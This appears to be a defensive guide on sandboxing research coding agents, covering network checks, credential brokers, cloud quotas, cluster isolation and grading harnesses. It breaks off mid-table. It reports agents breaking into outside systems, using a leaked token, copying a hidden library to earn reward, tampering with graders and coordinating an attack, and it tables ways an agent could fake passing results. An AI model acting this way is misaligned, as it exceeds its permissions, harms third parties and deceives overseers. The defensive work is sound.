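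In AISI's test, about one run in 12 contained an unsanctioned action, while Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. The gap doesn't measure the effect of open internet access, because AISI's figure comes from one difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the permitted scope as the only way to succeed. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so its rate is a poor guide to ordinary coding work.

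Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were unsurprising without it. AISI says such settings had been common in testing and that it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding detailed network controls and will require people to justify connecting an evaluation to the internet.

Coding agents often get open internet access so they can download tools. A package mirror would meet most of that need without letting an agent reach the rest of the internet.

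### Testing the limit from inside the sandbox

The companies in the Irregular cases relied on a description of the network that nobody had adequately checked. Reading the logs afterwards was a poor substitute for checking the network. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. At that rate, about one in 23,500, checking a small sample of logs would probably have found nothing. The search also missed another set of runs with internet access, and Anthropic later widened it to about 481 million transcripts.

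The open connection itself would have been much easier to find, because a test doesn't have to wait for a model to misuse it. A short script, run inside the sandbox before the agent starts, can try several routes:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Contact the package mirror | Succeeds |
| Contact an unlisted website by name | Fails |
| Contact an outside server by its numerical address | Fails |
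| Look up an unlisted name | Fails |
| Open the mirror's administration page | Fails |

The successful connection matters because a broken script could fail every test and make an open sandbox look closed. If the setting is "none", the researcher can check that the script is able to connect by running it outside the sandbox. The harness should start the script and read the results, because the agent's statement that it has no internet access would be no more reliable than the statement in Irregular's prompts.

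The script has to run in the environment the agent will use, because a sandbox that works on the researcher's workstation may be missing on a rented server. Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as MCP servers, need separate tests.

Anthropic recommends verifying the network before every evaluation, and Irregular plans to recheck its test setups before each run because environments change. A long job should also repeat the check while it runs, because someone might add a site to the allowlist or restart a proxy with the wrong settings. Running a five-second script every ten minutes would take about four minutes in total over an eight-hour job.

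A test can show only that the routes tested are closed, so Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real runs begin, under close supervision and without internet access. Most coding projects don't need to go that far. The researcher could get some of the same protection from a second, independent limit, such as a firewall outside the microVM that allows traffic only to the mirror and the model's servers.

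If a route that should be closed turns out to be open, the job should stop automatically. Anthropic's new monitor for its own evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. OpenAI also expected an automatic stop in the September incident, but it didn't work, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Before relying on an automatic stop overnight, the researcher should open a blocked route on purpose and check that the job ends.

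## How can an agent start cloud jobs without putting an account at risk?

The simulator sweep needs a connection to the cloud provider, so the network limit has to allow that connection. The credential attached to each request determines what the agent can do through it. With the group's general key, the agent could start hundreds of machines or delete a colleague's data without leaving its sandbox.

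### Why a local sandbox does not contain a cloud command

When the agent submits a job, the command on the workstation only writes a short request, signs it with a key and sends it to the provider. The provider checks the signature, looks up what the key permits and starts the machines in its own data centre. A request to delete a database leaves the workstation in the same way, over the same permitted connection.

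Permissions on the provider's side therefore set the effective limits. Most providers organise these into roles, which people and programs take on temporarily. AWS recommends roles because they provide temporary credentials. In AWS, a role's trust policy determines who can take it on, and administrators can add further conditions.

According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS no longer accepts them. If a harmful package copies a one-hour credential at 2 a.m., the copy stops working by 3 a.m., whereas a permanent key would work until someone noticed the theft and cancelled it. But a short lifetime doesn't limit what a credential permits, so a thief who copied one with enough access could still delete a database in seconds.

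Where the agent runs also affects which credentials it can use, as AWS points out in its guidance on agents. On a workstation, the agent can often use the researcher's own login. A rented server may have its own role, and programs on it can get temporary credentials for that role from a local identity service, often called the metadata service. This lets the simulator save its results without storing a key in a file, but an agent on the server may also get cloud permissions that nobody meant to give it. If the researcher moves her agent to a rented server, she should either give the server no role or block the sandbox from reaching the identity service.

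### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds the real keys and attaches them only to requests it has checked. Claude Code on the web uses one for GitHub. Each session runs in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic describes what happens when the agent pushes code:

1. The git program in the virtual machine sends the push to a proxy, using a limited credential.
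2. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the request. It refuses to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push.

The proxy also blocks GitHub API requests about repositories the user hasn't attached to the session. A harmful program in the virtual machine could misuse the connection during the session, but it couldn't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

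In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the proxy checked that the agent was pushing only to the session's configured branch. But the current documentation says that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update" and recommends setting branch rules on GitHub. Anyone who relied on the 2025 description could have left the main branch open to pushes from the agent.

A broker protects a key only if there isn't another copy in the sandbox. Any command in a Claude Code cloud session can read the environment variables a user has set, including a GitHub token. For other services, Anthropic offers "network secrets", which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Every session in the same cloud environment can use the secret, whoever started it. Adding a secret also allows connections to the sites listed for it, even if the network setting would otherwise block them.

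The same design works on a developer's own computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that looks up the real key and adds it to the request, while the sandbox holds only a placeholder. But Docker warns that signing in from inside the sandbox can write real credentials there. Cloudflare (2026) offers similar protection for its hosted sandboxes.

Hiding a key from an agent doesn't reduce the key's permissions. Anthropic tells administrators that "Claude can never exceed what the key allows", but the agent may still be able to do everything the key does allow. At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it, but if the broker had attached that token to the agent's requests to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the volume. Anthropic therefore advises connecting a dedicated account for the agent instead of a personal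 login.

Some brokers can also block requests that the key would permit. In an example from NVIDIA, a proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub but not write to it, by checking the type of each web request. This check is less useful for cloud jobs because some providers use the same type of request to list jobs and to cancel them. For those providers, the broker also has to check the request's address or contents.

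### Using a broker with a cloud account

Anthropic says that Claude Tag, its agent for Slack channels, can use AWS and Google Cloud without Anthropic storing a long-lived key for the customer's account. When the agent makes a request to AWS, Anthropic issues a signed identity token that names the customer's organisation, the agent and the destination, and is valid for 10 minutes. AWS exchanges the token for a temporary credential, and a proxy signs the agent's request with that credential. The model and the sandbox receive neither the token nor the credential.

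The customer has to configure the role to check the organisation named in the token. Tokens for all Claude Tag customers come from the same issuer, so a valid signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token to one of them. Without this check, the role could accept another customer's agent.

AWS's command-line program normally signs each request with a key before sending it. Anthropic describes how customers who store an AWS key with the broker can keep that key out of the sandbox. The program signs with placeholder values, and the proxy removes that signature and signs the request again with the real key.

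For Google Cloud, Anthropic offers a setting that blocks requests to create new credentials or change permissions, even if the role allows them. It also blocks many services that run jobs, including Google Kubernetes Engine, presumably because a job can obtain the credentials of the identity it runs under. A group that runs its sweep on one of these services would have to turn the setting off and rely on Google's permissions alone.

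The agent's role should limit storage access to the group's own storage, even if a list of permitted sites already restricts the agent's network access. Many AWS services use the same addresses for all customers, so the list limits which services the agent can contact but not whose account it can reach. The agent could copy the group's files to a stranger's storage if the permissions on both sides allowed it.

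The group could also write a small broker for its sweeps. Instead of a cloud credential, the agent would get a single tool that accepts a settings file. Before submitting anything, the broker would count the runs in the file, check that the mesh spacing was within a normal range and calculate the maximum cost. Podala Narasimha similarly argues for checking a tool's arguments, since the same command can be harmless with one number and disastrous with another. Somebody would have to maintain the broker, and it would catch only the mistakes its rules covered.

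### A set-up for the simulator sweep

The researcher's group should first create a separate cloud account, or a separate project on Google Cloud, containing only what the sweep needs. A mistake in the agent's role then won't expose colleagues' jobs, unless someone has given the new account access to the old one. The group can set the remaining limits inside the new account. The costs below assume that each GPU rents for $3 an hour.

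| Control | Setting | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | Submit and view jobs, and stop those with the sweep's label | Other jobs in the same account |
| Permission changes | No right to create keys, edit roles or choose a different role for a job | The agent's ability to widen its own access |
| The jobs' role | Read the input files and add new results | Damage by the simulator or its libraries |
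| GPU quota | 32 at once | Spending to $96 an hour |
| Limits on each job | One GPU for at most eight hours | Each job to $24 |
| Number of jobs | 160, including retries | The whole sweep to $3,840 |

On AWS, the broker could attach the label as a session tag when it takes on the role. AWS says these tags last only for the session and can control access. The role could then allow the agent to stop only jobs with a matching tag. It must also prevent the agent from changing the tags on existing jobs. Otherwise, the agent could put the sweep's tag on another job and then stop it.

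The ban on choosing a job's role is easy to overlook, but it matters because code in a cloud job has that role's permissions. If the agent could submit a job under an administrator's role, its own narrow role would offer little protection. The group should name the one role that the sweep's jobs can use.

### Why a spending alert is not a limit

Suppose the agent starts 64 GPUs at 18:00 on Friday and a fault in the job script keeps them running after the work is done. By 08:00 on Monday, they have run for 62 hours:

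64 GPUs × 62 hours × $3 = $11,904

A spending alert would arrive hours after the spending. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and 64 GPUs cost $2,304 in 12 hours. The billing data behind those budgets may be even older, since AWS promises only to update it at least once a day. One user reported on AWS's support forum that their first warning came when the charges were already several times the budget (*Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*).

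The alert also helps only if someone reads it, including outside working hours. AWS can automatically apply a policy that denies new resources, but this depends on the same delayed data and doesn't switch off machines that are already running.

A hard quota blocks requests before the money is spent. If the quota is 32 GPUs, the provider refuses the request for a thirty-third. However, a quota limits only the rate of spending. Thirty-two GPUs left on for the same weekend would still cost $5,952, so each job needs a time limit too. A cap of 8 GPUs and 4 hours, for example, limits one job to $96. The agent could still submit that job 100 times and spend $9,600, so the number of jobs also needs a cap.

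A four-hour limit would be too short for this sweep, because each run takes six hours on one GPU. An eight-hour limit per job caps the sweep's cost at $3,840, compared with an expected $2,880. The 160 runs would take 30 hours on 32 GPUs, so a sweep that started at 18:00 on Friday would finish around midnight on Saturday.

These limits also reduce the cost of choosing the wrong mesh spacing. Each run would need about 96 hours, but the provider would end it after eight. The group would get no results, but its bill would be at most $3,840 instead of $46,000. If the broker waited for one trial run to finish before releasing the other 159, the loss would be $24.

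Some providers offer no direct limit on the number of jobs. Kubernetes can limit how many Jobs exist in a namespace, a named division of a cluster. Where there is no such limit, the group's broker can count the jobs. Retries should count toward the limit, because a job that fails after seven hours and starts again costs nearly twice as much.

Budget alerts are still useful for charges that build up slowly. Storing and downloading the sweep's files may cost money, and the GPU limits don't cover those charges.

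### Separating the plan from the change

Teams often manage their cloud accounts, databases and networks with Terraform. Its plan command lists what it would create, change or destroy, and its apply command makes the changes. An agent can safely do much of the work if its role lets it read the current resources and prepare a plan but not apply one. A person can then review the saved plan, and a separate system with its own role can apply it. If Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as out of date.

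At DataTalks.Club, such a plan would have listed the database among the resources to destroy. A script can also reject every plan that contains a deletion, so the safeguard doesn't depend on someone noticing the deletion in a long list.

Podala Narasimha proposes the same separation for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. Before the agent makes a risky change to a live service, a person sees the call's exact arguments and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for a different change.

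Services such as Terraform Cloud or Atlantis can undo the separation, because they can apply a plan when someone comments on a pull request. Claude Code can reply to review comments from the user's GitHub account while it repairs a pull request. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger such services, and suggests turning off automatic repairs in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure. Requiring approval from an account that the agent can't use would also prevent its replies alone from deploying infrastructure.

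Preparing a plan also carries some risk, because Terraform runs plug-ins at this stage and its state file can contain passwords. The agent should prepare plans inside its sandbox, with read-only credentials and a state file that contains only the secrets the agent needs.

### Rules that refuse deletion

A provider can also refuse dangerous changes when they arrive. Podala Narasimha's article, from October 2026, includes an example for Kubernetes. The cluster's central server checks each request from an agent's identity and refuses it if the agent is trying to:

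- change anything in the namespaces reserved for Kubernetes itself or for the agents
- delete a workload, in which case the error message tells the agent to propose the change for review
- reduce a workload to zero running copies.

The server enforces these rules, so they apply even if the agent obtains a valid token and bypasses the gateway that normally checks its tool calls.

The example needs changes before it would protect a sweep. It covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, which run continuous services, whereas a sweep would normally use batch Jobs. It also applies only to identities in the agents' own namespace. In Podala Narasimha's design, separate tool servers make the changes, so the rules have to cover those servers' identities as well. The rules stop an agent from scaling a service down to nothing, but stopping it from scaling up to a thousand copies requires a quota.

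Limiting deletion to Jobs with the sweep's label would suit the researcher better than banning it completely, because the agent needs to stop its own failed runs.

Many providers offer deletion protection for databases and other stored data, which blocks deletion until someone turns the setting off. This works well against honest mistakes, but an overeager agent might turn it off, much as the models in Lim and Neo's tests removed the protection from read-only files. The agent's role therefore shouldn't include permission to change the setting. Deletion protection also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent with ordinary write access could still empty every table.

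Backups protect against that case if the agent can't reach them. The group should keep them in another account, where the agent's role has no permissions. Ideally, the backup account copies the data itself, so that nothing in the working account has a credential for changing the backups. It should also keep older versions, because otherwise, if the agent corrupts the reference results, the next backup could replace the last good copy.

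### Stopping the agent and its jobs

Ending the agent's session doesn't stop the sweep, because the provider already has the jobs. A stop control therefore has to act on both, and the order matters:

1. Disconnect the agent from the broker and revoke its credentials, so that it can't submit anything else.
2. Cancel the jobs still in the queue, which would otherwise start as GPUs became free.
3. End the running jobs that have the sweep's label.
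4. Check that no GPUs are still running in the account.

The credentials Claude Tag gets from an AWS role last an hour, and Anthropic points administrators to an AWS option that revokes active sessions sooner. The broker can still request new credentials after a revocation, so the control also has to remove the broker's connection.

Podala Narasimha describes a similar control that revokes the agent's identity, shuts the agent down and cuts off its network access. He argues that revoking the identity is enough to stop the agent, because the agent can act only through the gateway. But revoking it wouldn't stop jobs the agent had already submitted, which run under their own role. If the researcher revoked only the agent's access, 32 newly started jobs could cost another $768 before reaching their time limits, and any queued jobs would add to that.

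The stop control needs a role that the agent can't use or change. It also has to start automatically, since nobody will be watching overnight. Instead of waiting for billing data, a small program outside the agent's sandbox could count the running GPUs every few minutes, multiply by the price and stop everything if the result exceeds a set amount. Podala Narasimha also suggests stopping an agent after repeated failures or refusals. He considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

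People will hesitate to stop jobs if doing so destroys a lot of work. Stopping 32 runs after five hours would waste $480 of GPU time if the simulator saved its results only at the end. If it saves its progress every half hour, the researcher can stop the runs on suspicion alone and lose at most $48.

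## What do simulators and shared clusters require?

Many research groups would run the turbine sweep on their university's cluster instead of on rented GPUs. The sweep would run under the researcher's own account, next to her colleagues' jobs, with access to data that her group may have spent years collecting. Simulators also cause problems wherever they run, because their input files can contain programs and a run that gives wrong results can look successful.

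### How a simulation differs from an ordinary coding task

Tests of ordinary software often finish in minutes, but a simulation can take hours or days, and its inputs may change in that time. According to the release notes for version 2.0.0 of OpenFOAM, an open-source package for simulating fluids, the solver re-reads certain settings files if someone edits them during a run. A user, or an agent with write access to the folder, can change the time step, the end time or the solver's tolerance without restarting. The settings a person checked before the job started may therefore not be the ones that produced the result. It is safer to run the job from a copy of the inputs that the agent can't change.

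Simulations may also need large datasets. Giving each of the sweep's 160 runs its own copy of a two-terabyte set of measurements would take 320 terabytes, so groups usually keep one shared copy. The agent's jobs should have read-only access to it.

A missing dataset can cause trouble too. In May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs couldn't find a protein database file it needed. It tried to get the file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, with an access token that another user had accidentally made public. Before she leaves, the researcher should check that all the data is in place and tell the agent to stop and report if anything is missing.

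Many commercial simulators won't start until they obtain a licence from a server on the network, so the sandbox's allowlist has to include that server. The group should also cap the number of jobs that run at the same time. If it owns 20 licences, an agent that starts 160 jobs at once could take all of them and leave colleagues unable to work.

### Input files that contain programs

An OpenFOAM simulation is a folder of text files that describe the mesh, the fluid and the solver's settings. Since version 2.0.0, these files can include C++ code, which OpenFOAM compiles and runs during the simulation. In one example from the release notes, the code sets how often to save results by dividing the length of the run by five. In another, it gradually increases a value at the edge of the simulated region.

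The same feature lets a simulation file from a stranger run any command the user could. *OpenCFD OpenFOAM Code Stream directive arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2026), a report by Cisco's security research group Talos, therefore rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.8 out of 10. Talos examined version 2506 from OpenCFD, one of the organisations that publish OpenFOAM. The `allowSystemOperations` setting, which controls the feature, is on by default, and OpenFOAM doesn't warn users that a simulation may run code from its input files.

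CFD Direct documents a separate version of OpenFOAM, and its *Where are the global settings for OpenFOAM?* lists the same default. The setting also controls a feature in OpenFOAM's *systemCall.C* that runs shell commands written in the input files.

Talos recommends turning the setting off, which is sensible for files from strangers but will break simulations that use the feature for ordinary calculations. It is best to turn it off explicitly, because Talos found that the feature stayed on when the setting was missing. In an earlier OpenCFD release of OpenFOAM, the source code in *dynamicCode.C* turns the feature off in that case.

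The setting offers little protection against the agent itself. CFD Direct explains that a file in the user's home directory or the simulation folder can override the installation's settings, so an agent that can edit the folder may be able to turn the feature back on. In the turbine task, the agent can add any code to the solver whatever the setting, so the sandbox has to impose the limits.

One of OpenFOAM's safeguards can cause a confusing error in a container. The OpenCFD version won't compile code from input files when it runs under an administrator account, which is the default in many Docker containers. A simulation that works on the researcher's workstation may therefore fail in the agent's sandbox. She should run the solver under an ordinary account there, so that the agent has no reason to remove the check.

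Chip simulators have similar features. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as SystemVerilog and simulate them before manufacture. A SystemVerilog file can run terminal commands using `$system`. Accellera's *Mantis 1863*, which proposed adding `$system` to the language standard, includes an example that renames a design file when the simulation starts.

SystemVerilog files can also call functions written in C. Song (2016), in *Suggestions for using DPI with Verilator*, reports that almost all major simulators support this. Verilator's *Connecting to Verilated Models* explains that one of them, the open-source Verilator, turns the circuit description into C++ code and build instructions. Simulating a circuit with Verilator therefore involves a build, so it needs the same isolation as other builds.

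A file can harm the program that reads it even if the file contains no code. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset in a common scientific format that can refer to other files. The server that processed the dataset then returned some of its own private files, including credentials. Programs that open an agent's simulation results should therefore also run in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

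### What a cluster's scheduler limits

People use a cluster by logging in to a shared machine and submitting jobs to a scheduler, such as Slurm. The user provides a script and requests processor cores, memory and a maximum running time. When a suitable machine is free, Slurm starts the script there under the user's account.

A Slurm job doesn't inherit the limits of the sandbox it was submitted from, because Slurm starts it outside that sandbox. A job that an agent submits from inside Codex's sandbox can therefore write anywhere the researcher can. It can also read the keys in her home directory, since most clusters make home directories available on every machine.

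SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm* explains that Slurm can use control groups to track a job's processes, limit its resources and collect statistics. Cluster administrators choose which limits to enforce.

| Resource | What Slurm can do |
|---|---|
| Running time | End the job when its time runs out |
| Processor cores | Keep the job on the cores it requested |
| Memory | Kill the parts of the job that exceed the limit |
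| GPUs | Block access to cards that Slurm gave to other jobs |
| Memory on a shared GPU | Hold each job to its share, on recent systems |
| Files | Nothing beyond the account's ordinary permissions |
| Network | Nothing; the cluster's own firewall applies |

Slurm's core limit is off by default, according to its manual page, *cgroup.conf(5) Slurm configuration file for the cgroup support*. An older Debian copy of the page lists the GPU limit as off by default too. SchedMD's *cgroup.conf.example* turns both on, along with limits on memory and swap (disk space used as extra memory). A cluster configured from the example is better protected than one left on the defaults, so the researcher should ask her administrators which limits apply.

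The limit on shared GPU memory is newer. If eight jobs have equal shares of an 80 GB card, each may use 10 GB. SchedMD says the limit requires Linux kernel 6.14 or later and a driver that supports it. Without such a driver, Slurm still places the jobs on the same card but doesn't enforce their shares, so the agent's job could use memory that a colleague's job needs.

All these limits protect the cluster and its other users. The best way to protect the researcher's own files is to give the agent a separate account, with read access to the reference data and write access to one results folder. File permissions would then restrict every job the agent submits, on every machine. The agent also couldn't cancel the researcher's jobs, because Slurm normally lets ordinary users cancel only their own.

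On some clusters, only named people can have accounts, so an agent can't have its own. In that case, a small program outside the sandbox, like the broker for cloud jobs, could use a fixed script to start each job in a container. This works only if the agent can't edit the script or contact Slurm directly.

### Why clusters use Apptainer instead of Docker

Docker's background service causes two problems on a cluster, according to the documentation for Apptainer, a container system designed for shared machines. Users can ask the service to do things they don't have permission to do themselves, and the service is hard to coordinate with a job scheduler. For example, a Slurm job's 64 GB memory limit might not apply to a container that Docker starts for that job.

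Apptainer instead starts each container as an ordinary process under the user's account. Slurm's limits apply to that process, and the container can't give the user extra permissions.

This protects the cluster from its users. According to Apptainer, accounts and file permissions keep people on a cluster from reading or disrupting each other's work. Neither protects the researcher from her agent, because the agent is using her account. The lecture notes *Apptainer/Singularity* contrast Docker's file system, which is isolated by default, with Apptainer's, which is integrated with the host's. Unless the administrators have changed the defaults, a program in an Apptainer container can usually read and write the user's home directory and use the host's network.

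*Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, the documentation for a sandbox that confines agents on clusters, says this difference exists because Apptainer was designed to run the same software reliably on different machines. The comparison comes from a project offering an alternative to Apptainer, with a warning that it isn't a formal security audit.

Apptainer can still be a useful boundary if the group configures it as one. Its `--containall` option leaves out the home directory. The submission script can then mount the solver and input files read-only, plus one writable folder for results. Bubblewrap and Landlock can impose similar file limits if the cluster supports them. The network needs a separate limit, such as a firewall rule that lets the agent's jobs contact only the licence server.

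### What a GPU exposes

A program in a container uses a GPU through the driver in the host's kernel. GPU drivers are large and complicated, and a flaw in one could let the program take control of the host. Slurm can limit which GPU a job uses, but it doesn't check what the job sends to the driver.

A virtual machine can instead take over a whole card (passthrough). The driver then runs in the virtual machine's own kernel, and the host's hardware restricts which parts of memory the card can access. This is a stronger boundary, but usually no one else can use the card at the same time. The operator should reset the card and clear its memory before giving it to another user.

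The group can avoid exposing a GPU to the agent's own environment by attaching one only to the jobs that run the simulation.

### When a failed task looks like a success

The researcher asked for a faster solver whose results still agree with the reference cases, but an agent could appear to achieve this without improving the solver.

Many solvers repeat a calculation until the residual, a measure of how far the current answer is from satisfying the equations, falls below a set tolerance. In OpenFOAM, this tolerance is a number in a settings file. Suppose the residual starts at 1 and falls tenfold every 400 repetitions. Reaching a tolerance of 0.00001 takes 2,000 repetitions, but reaching 0.01 takes only 800. The agent could make the simulation 2.5 times faster by changing this one number, and the run would still end normally.

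| What the agent changes | What the researcher sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens the solver's tolerance | A faster run that ends normally | Running the new solver with the original settings |
| Simulates less time | A faster run that ends normally | Comparing the end time with the one she asked for |
| Widens the margin of error in a test | Every test passes | Running the original tests |
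| Replaces the reference results with new output | Perfect agreement | Comparing with a protected copy |
| Switches to a simulator that skips a check | Every test passes | Running the check in another tool |

The case in the last row can occur in chip design. Verilator's *Input Languages* says the simulator ignores timing checks, which test whether signals arrive early or late enough for the circuit to work. A design can therefore pass in Verilator but fail at the chip's intended speed. Verilator also mostly treats every signal as 0 or 1, so tests for unknown values won't find any. Verilator's documentation recommends checking that a circuit resets properly by starting it with all zeros, then all ones, then several sets of random values, and comparing the results.

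An agent can make any of these changes honestly. Engineers often loosen a tolerance to save time, and an agent might do so for the same reason and mention it in its summary. The researcher should set the tolerance, end time and margin of error before the work starts, and store them where the agent can't change them.

OpenAI found a more deliberate example in a training run. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent could compare its version's output with the hidden library's. The agent found a weakness in the barrier between its own files and the library, and used it to copy the library into its answer. It received a reward for this, so the training made such behaviour more likely.

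Making the library read-only would not have been enough, because the agent only needed to read it. Read-only access doesn't protect simulation results either, since an agent that can read every reference result could write a solver that recognises those cases and prints the expected numbers. The researcher can let the agent read a few cases for debugging, but should keep others where it can't read them.

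OpenAI says most of the cheating it found was simpler and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Deleting the hidden cases from the latest version of a repository is therefore not enough, because earlier versions may still contain them. The researcher should give the agent a copy of the project without its history, or keep the hidden cases in a separate repository from the start.

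Some of OpenAI's models also tried to mislead automated graders by erasing records or adding code to the container where grading took place. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. It found little evidence that the models tried to deceive human reviewers.

Impossible tasks seem to make this behaviour more likely. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The figures come from hacking tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would cheat. But if the researcher demands a tenfold speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, she gives the agent a reason to look for a shortcut, so she should say that "no safe improvement found" is an acceptable result.

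### Grading the solver outside the agent's reach

The new solver is the agent's own program, so it can do harm while someone is testing it. If it runs next to the grading code, it could read the expected answers or change the verdict. The group can separate the two:

1. The harness copies the solver's source code out of the agent's sandbox. It leaves behind the agent's tests and settings, and a person reviews any change to the build scripts.
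2. A fresh sandbox builds the solver and runs it with the researcher's settings. This sandbox has no network connection and doesn't contain the expected answers.
3. A program outside the sandbox measures how long the run takes, because the solver could print a false time.
4. A second sandbox receives the output files and compares them with the reference results.
5. The agent learns whether its solver passed, but doesn't get detailed scores for the hidden cases. With enough detailed scores, it could adjust the solver to fit those cases without making it accurate in general.

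The grading sandbox can also test the physics without a reference result. In a steady flow, the mass of air entering the simulated region should equal the mass leaving it. Running a few cases on a finer mesh should change the answer only slightly. These tests may catch errors that the reference cases miss, but they can't prove the solver is right.

### When the output controls physical equipment

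Suppose the group uses the results of the sweep to set the blade angles of a test turbine. A wrong result could break the turbine or injure someone, and restoring a backup wouldn't undo the damage. A person who understands the equipment should approve the exact file before anyone sends it to the turbine. The controller can compare the file's hash with the approved one and reject the file if the agent has edited it since approval.

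The controller also needs to enforce its own limits on blade angle and rotation speed, even for an approved file. The agent should have no credentials for the controller and no network route to it. For the first run, the group could turn the blades slowly and compare the measured forces with the predicted ones. If they differ by more than an agreed amount, the controller should stop the turbine. The people in the room should always have within reach an emergency stop that works without the agent's software, the cluster or the network.

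## How are agents kept apart from one another?

One person can run several coding agents at once, on a single computer or on rented machines. Even agents with separate sandboxes usually share something, such as a folder, a database, a package mirror or a key. Most of the problems caused by this sharing are accidental, but in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared package mirror to organise an attack on another company.

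### Collisions between parallel agents

Suppose the researcher runs three agents on the turbine simulator. One speeds up the solver, one writes new tests, and one builds a web page that plots the results. If all three work in the same folder under her account, they can interfere with one another in several ways.

| What the agents share | What can go wrong | A simple fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | The testing agent compiles the solver while another agent is halfway through an edit | A separate copy of the project for each agent |
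| A port, the number that directs a network connection to one program | Two agents start a web page on port 8000, and one of them tests the other's page | A different port for each agent |
| A test database | One agent's tests empty a table that another agent's tests are reading | A separate database for each agent |
| Job names | Two agents submit jobs called "sweep-test", and one cancels the other's | A prefix that identifies the agent |

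A person who sees a strange failure may ask whether a colleague has changed something, but an agent is more likely to treat the failure as part of its task. The testing agent might try to repair solver code that another agent was about to finish, or stop a program that is using the port it needs. The honest mistakes Anthropic describes include mistaking a shared resource for a test copy and mistaking somebody else's branch for the agent's own. Both are easier to make when three agents create similar branches on the same afternoon.

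Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* advises engineers to split work into tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's edits, but their changes can still be incompatible. If one agent renames a function while another writes tests that call it by the old name, the merged code fails even though each agent's work passes on its own. Someone therefore has to build and test the merged version.

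### What a Git worktree separates

A Git worktree is an extra working folder for a repository, with its own files and branch. Claude Code can create one for each session and for each subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of its task. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, one command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request. In agent teams, an experimental feature, several sessions work under a lead agent without separate worktrees, so the user has to divide the files among them.

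By default, a new worktree starts from the main branch on the server. If the researcher hasn't pushed her latest solver changes, the agents won't have them. A setting makes new worktrees start from her current commit instead.

Claude Code tries to keep an agent inside its worktree. It stops the editing tools from changing the main copy of the project, and it blocks shell commands that run there or point git at it. But Anthropic says these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still overwrite a file in the main copy unless the user's permission rules or sandbox prevent it.

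Worktrees also share files and permissions. They all write to the repository's single `.git` folder. If the researcher chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command in one worktree, the approval applies in every other worktree of that repository and remains after she deletes the first. She can also list private files, such as a `.env` file of passwords, for Claude Code to copy into each new worktree, but this gives every agent the same passwords.

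Containers and microVMs separate more:

| What two agents might share | Separate worktrees | Separate containers | Separate microVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Separate | Separate, unless both attach the same folder | Separate, unless both attach the same folder |
| Git history and settings | Shared | Separate if each has its own clone | Separate if each has its own clone |
| Ports and running programs | Shared | Separate, unless both use the host's network | Separate |
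| The kernel | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Package mirrors, caches and cloud accounts | Shared | Shared, unless someone separates them | Shared, unless someone separates them |

Worktrees with different ports may be enough for three agents that only edit and test code under supervision. Agents that install packages or run all night should each have a container or microVM. Neither setup keeps agents apart when they use the services in the last row of the table, because those services are outside the machine.

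### How authority passes from one agent to another

Auto mode checks a task when a coordinating agent hands it to a helper and again when the helper finishes. The two checks catch different problems.

Suppose a researcher asks a coordinating agent to free disk space by deleting her old test output. The agent decides that a colleague's mesh folder is probably old too, and tells a helper agent to delete it. A classifier that read only the helper's session would mistake the coordinator's instruction for the user's request and find nothing wrong. Anthropic lets the classifier refuse the task at the hand-off. At that point it still has the researcher's original request, which covered only her own test output.

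The check on what a helper sends back is meant to catch one that was given a harmless task, such as reading a library's documentation, and then followed an instruction planted in the text. The check only adds a warning, so a false alarm doesn't discard an hour of good work. The warning can stop the coordinator from trusting a bad answer, but it can't restore a file the helper has already deleted.

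A vague instruction can weaken both checks. "Tidy up the data folder" may look reasonable when the coordinator sends it, but it lets the helper choose what to delete. The harness could reduce this problem by sending the user's original words with every task. Permissions limit helpers more firmly. A helper that reads documentation doesn't need a shell or a cloud key, and no helper should be able to do anything its coordinator can't.

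Agents can also exchange messages as equals. Members of an agent team write to each other directly, and another Claude Code feature can pass messages between a user's sessions on different machines. A message from another agent is best treated like the contents of a web page, as information that may be useful but doesn't grant permission. If one agent asks whether it may cancel job 4471 and another replies "yes", the person who owns the job still hasn't agreed.

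### Where shared writable state hides

Shared writable state is any file store, cache, database or service that more than one agent can read and change. It can carry a harmful file from one agent to another, as the shared cache did in the attack on Cline. It can also carry messages, which are harder to notice because the service may not look like storage.

| Place | Why agents use it | What one agent could leave for another |
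|---|---|---|
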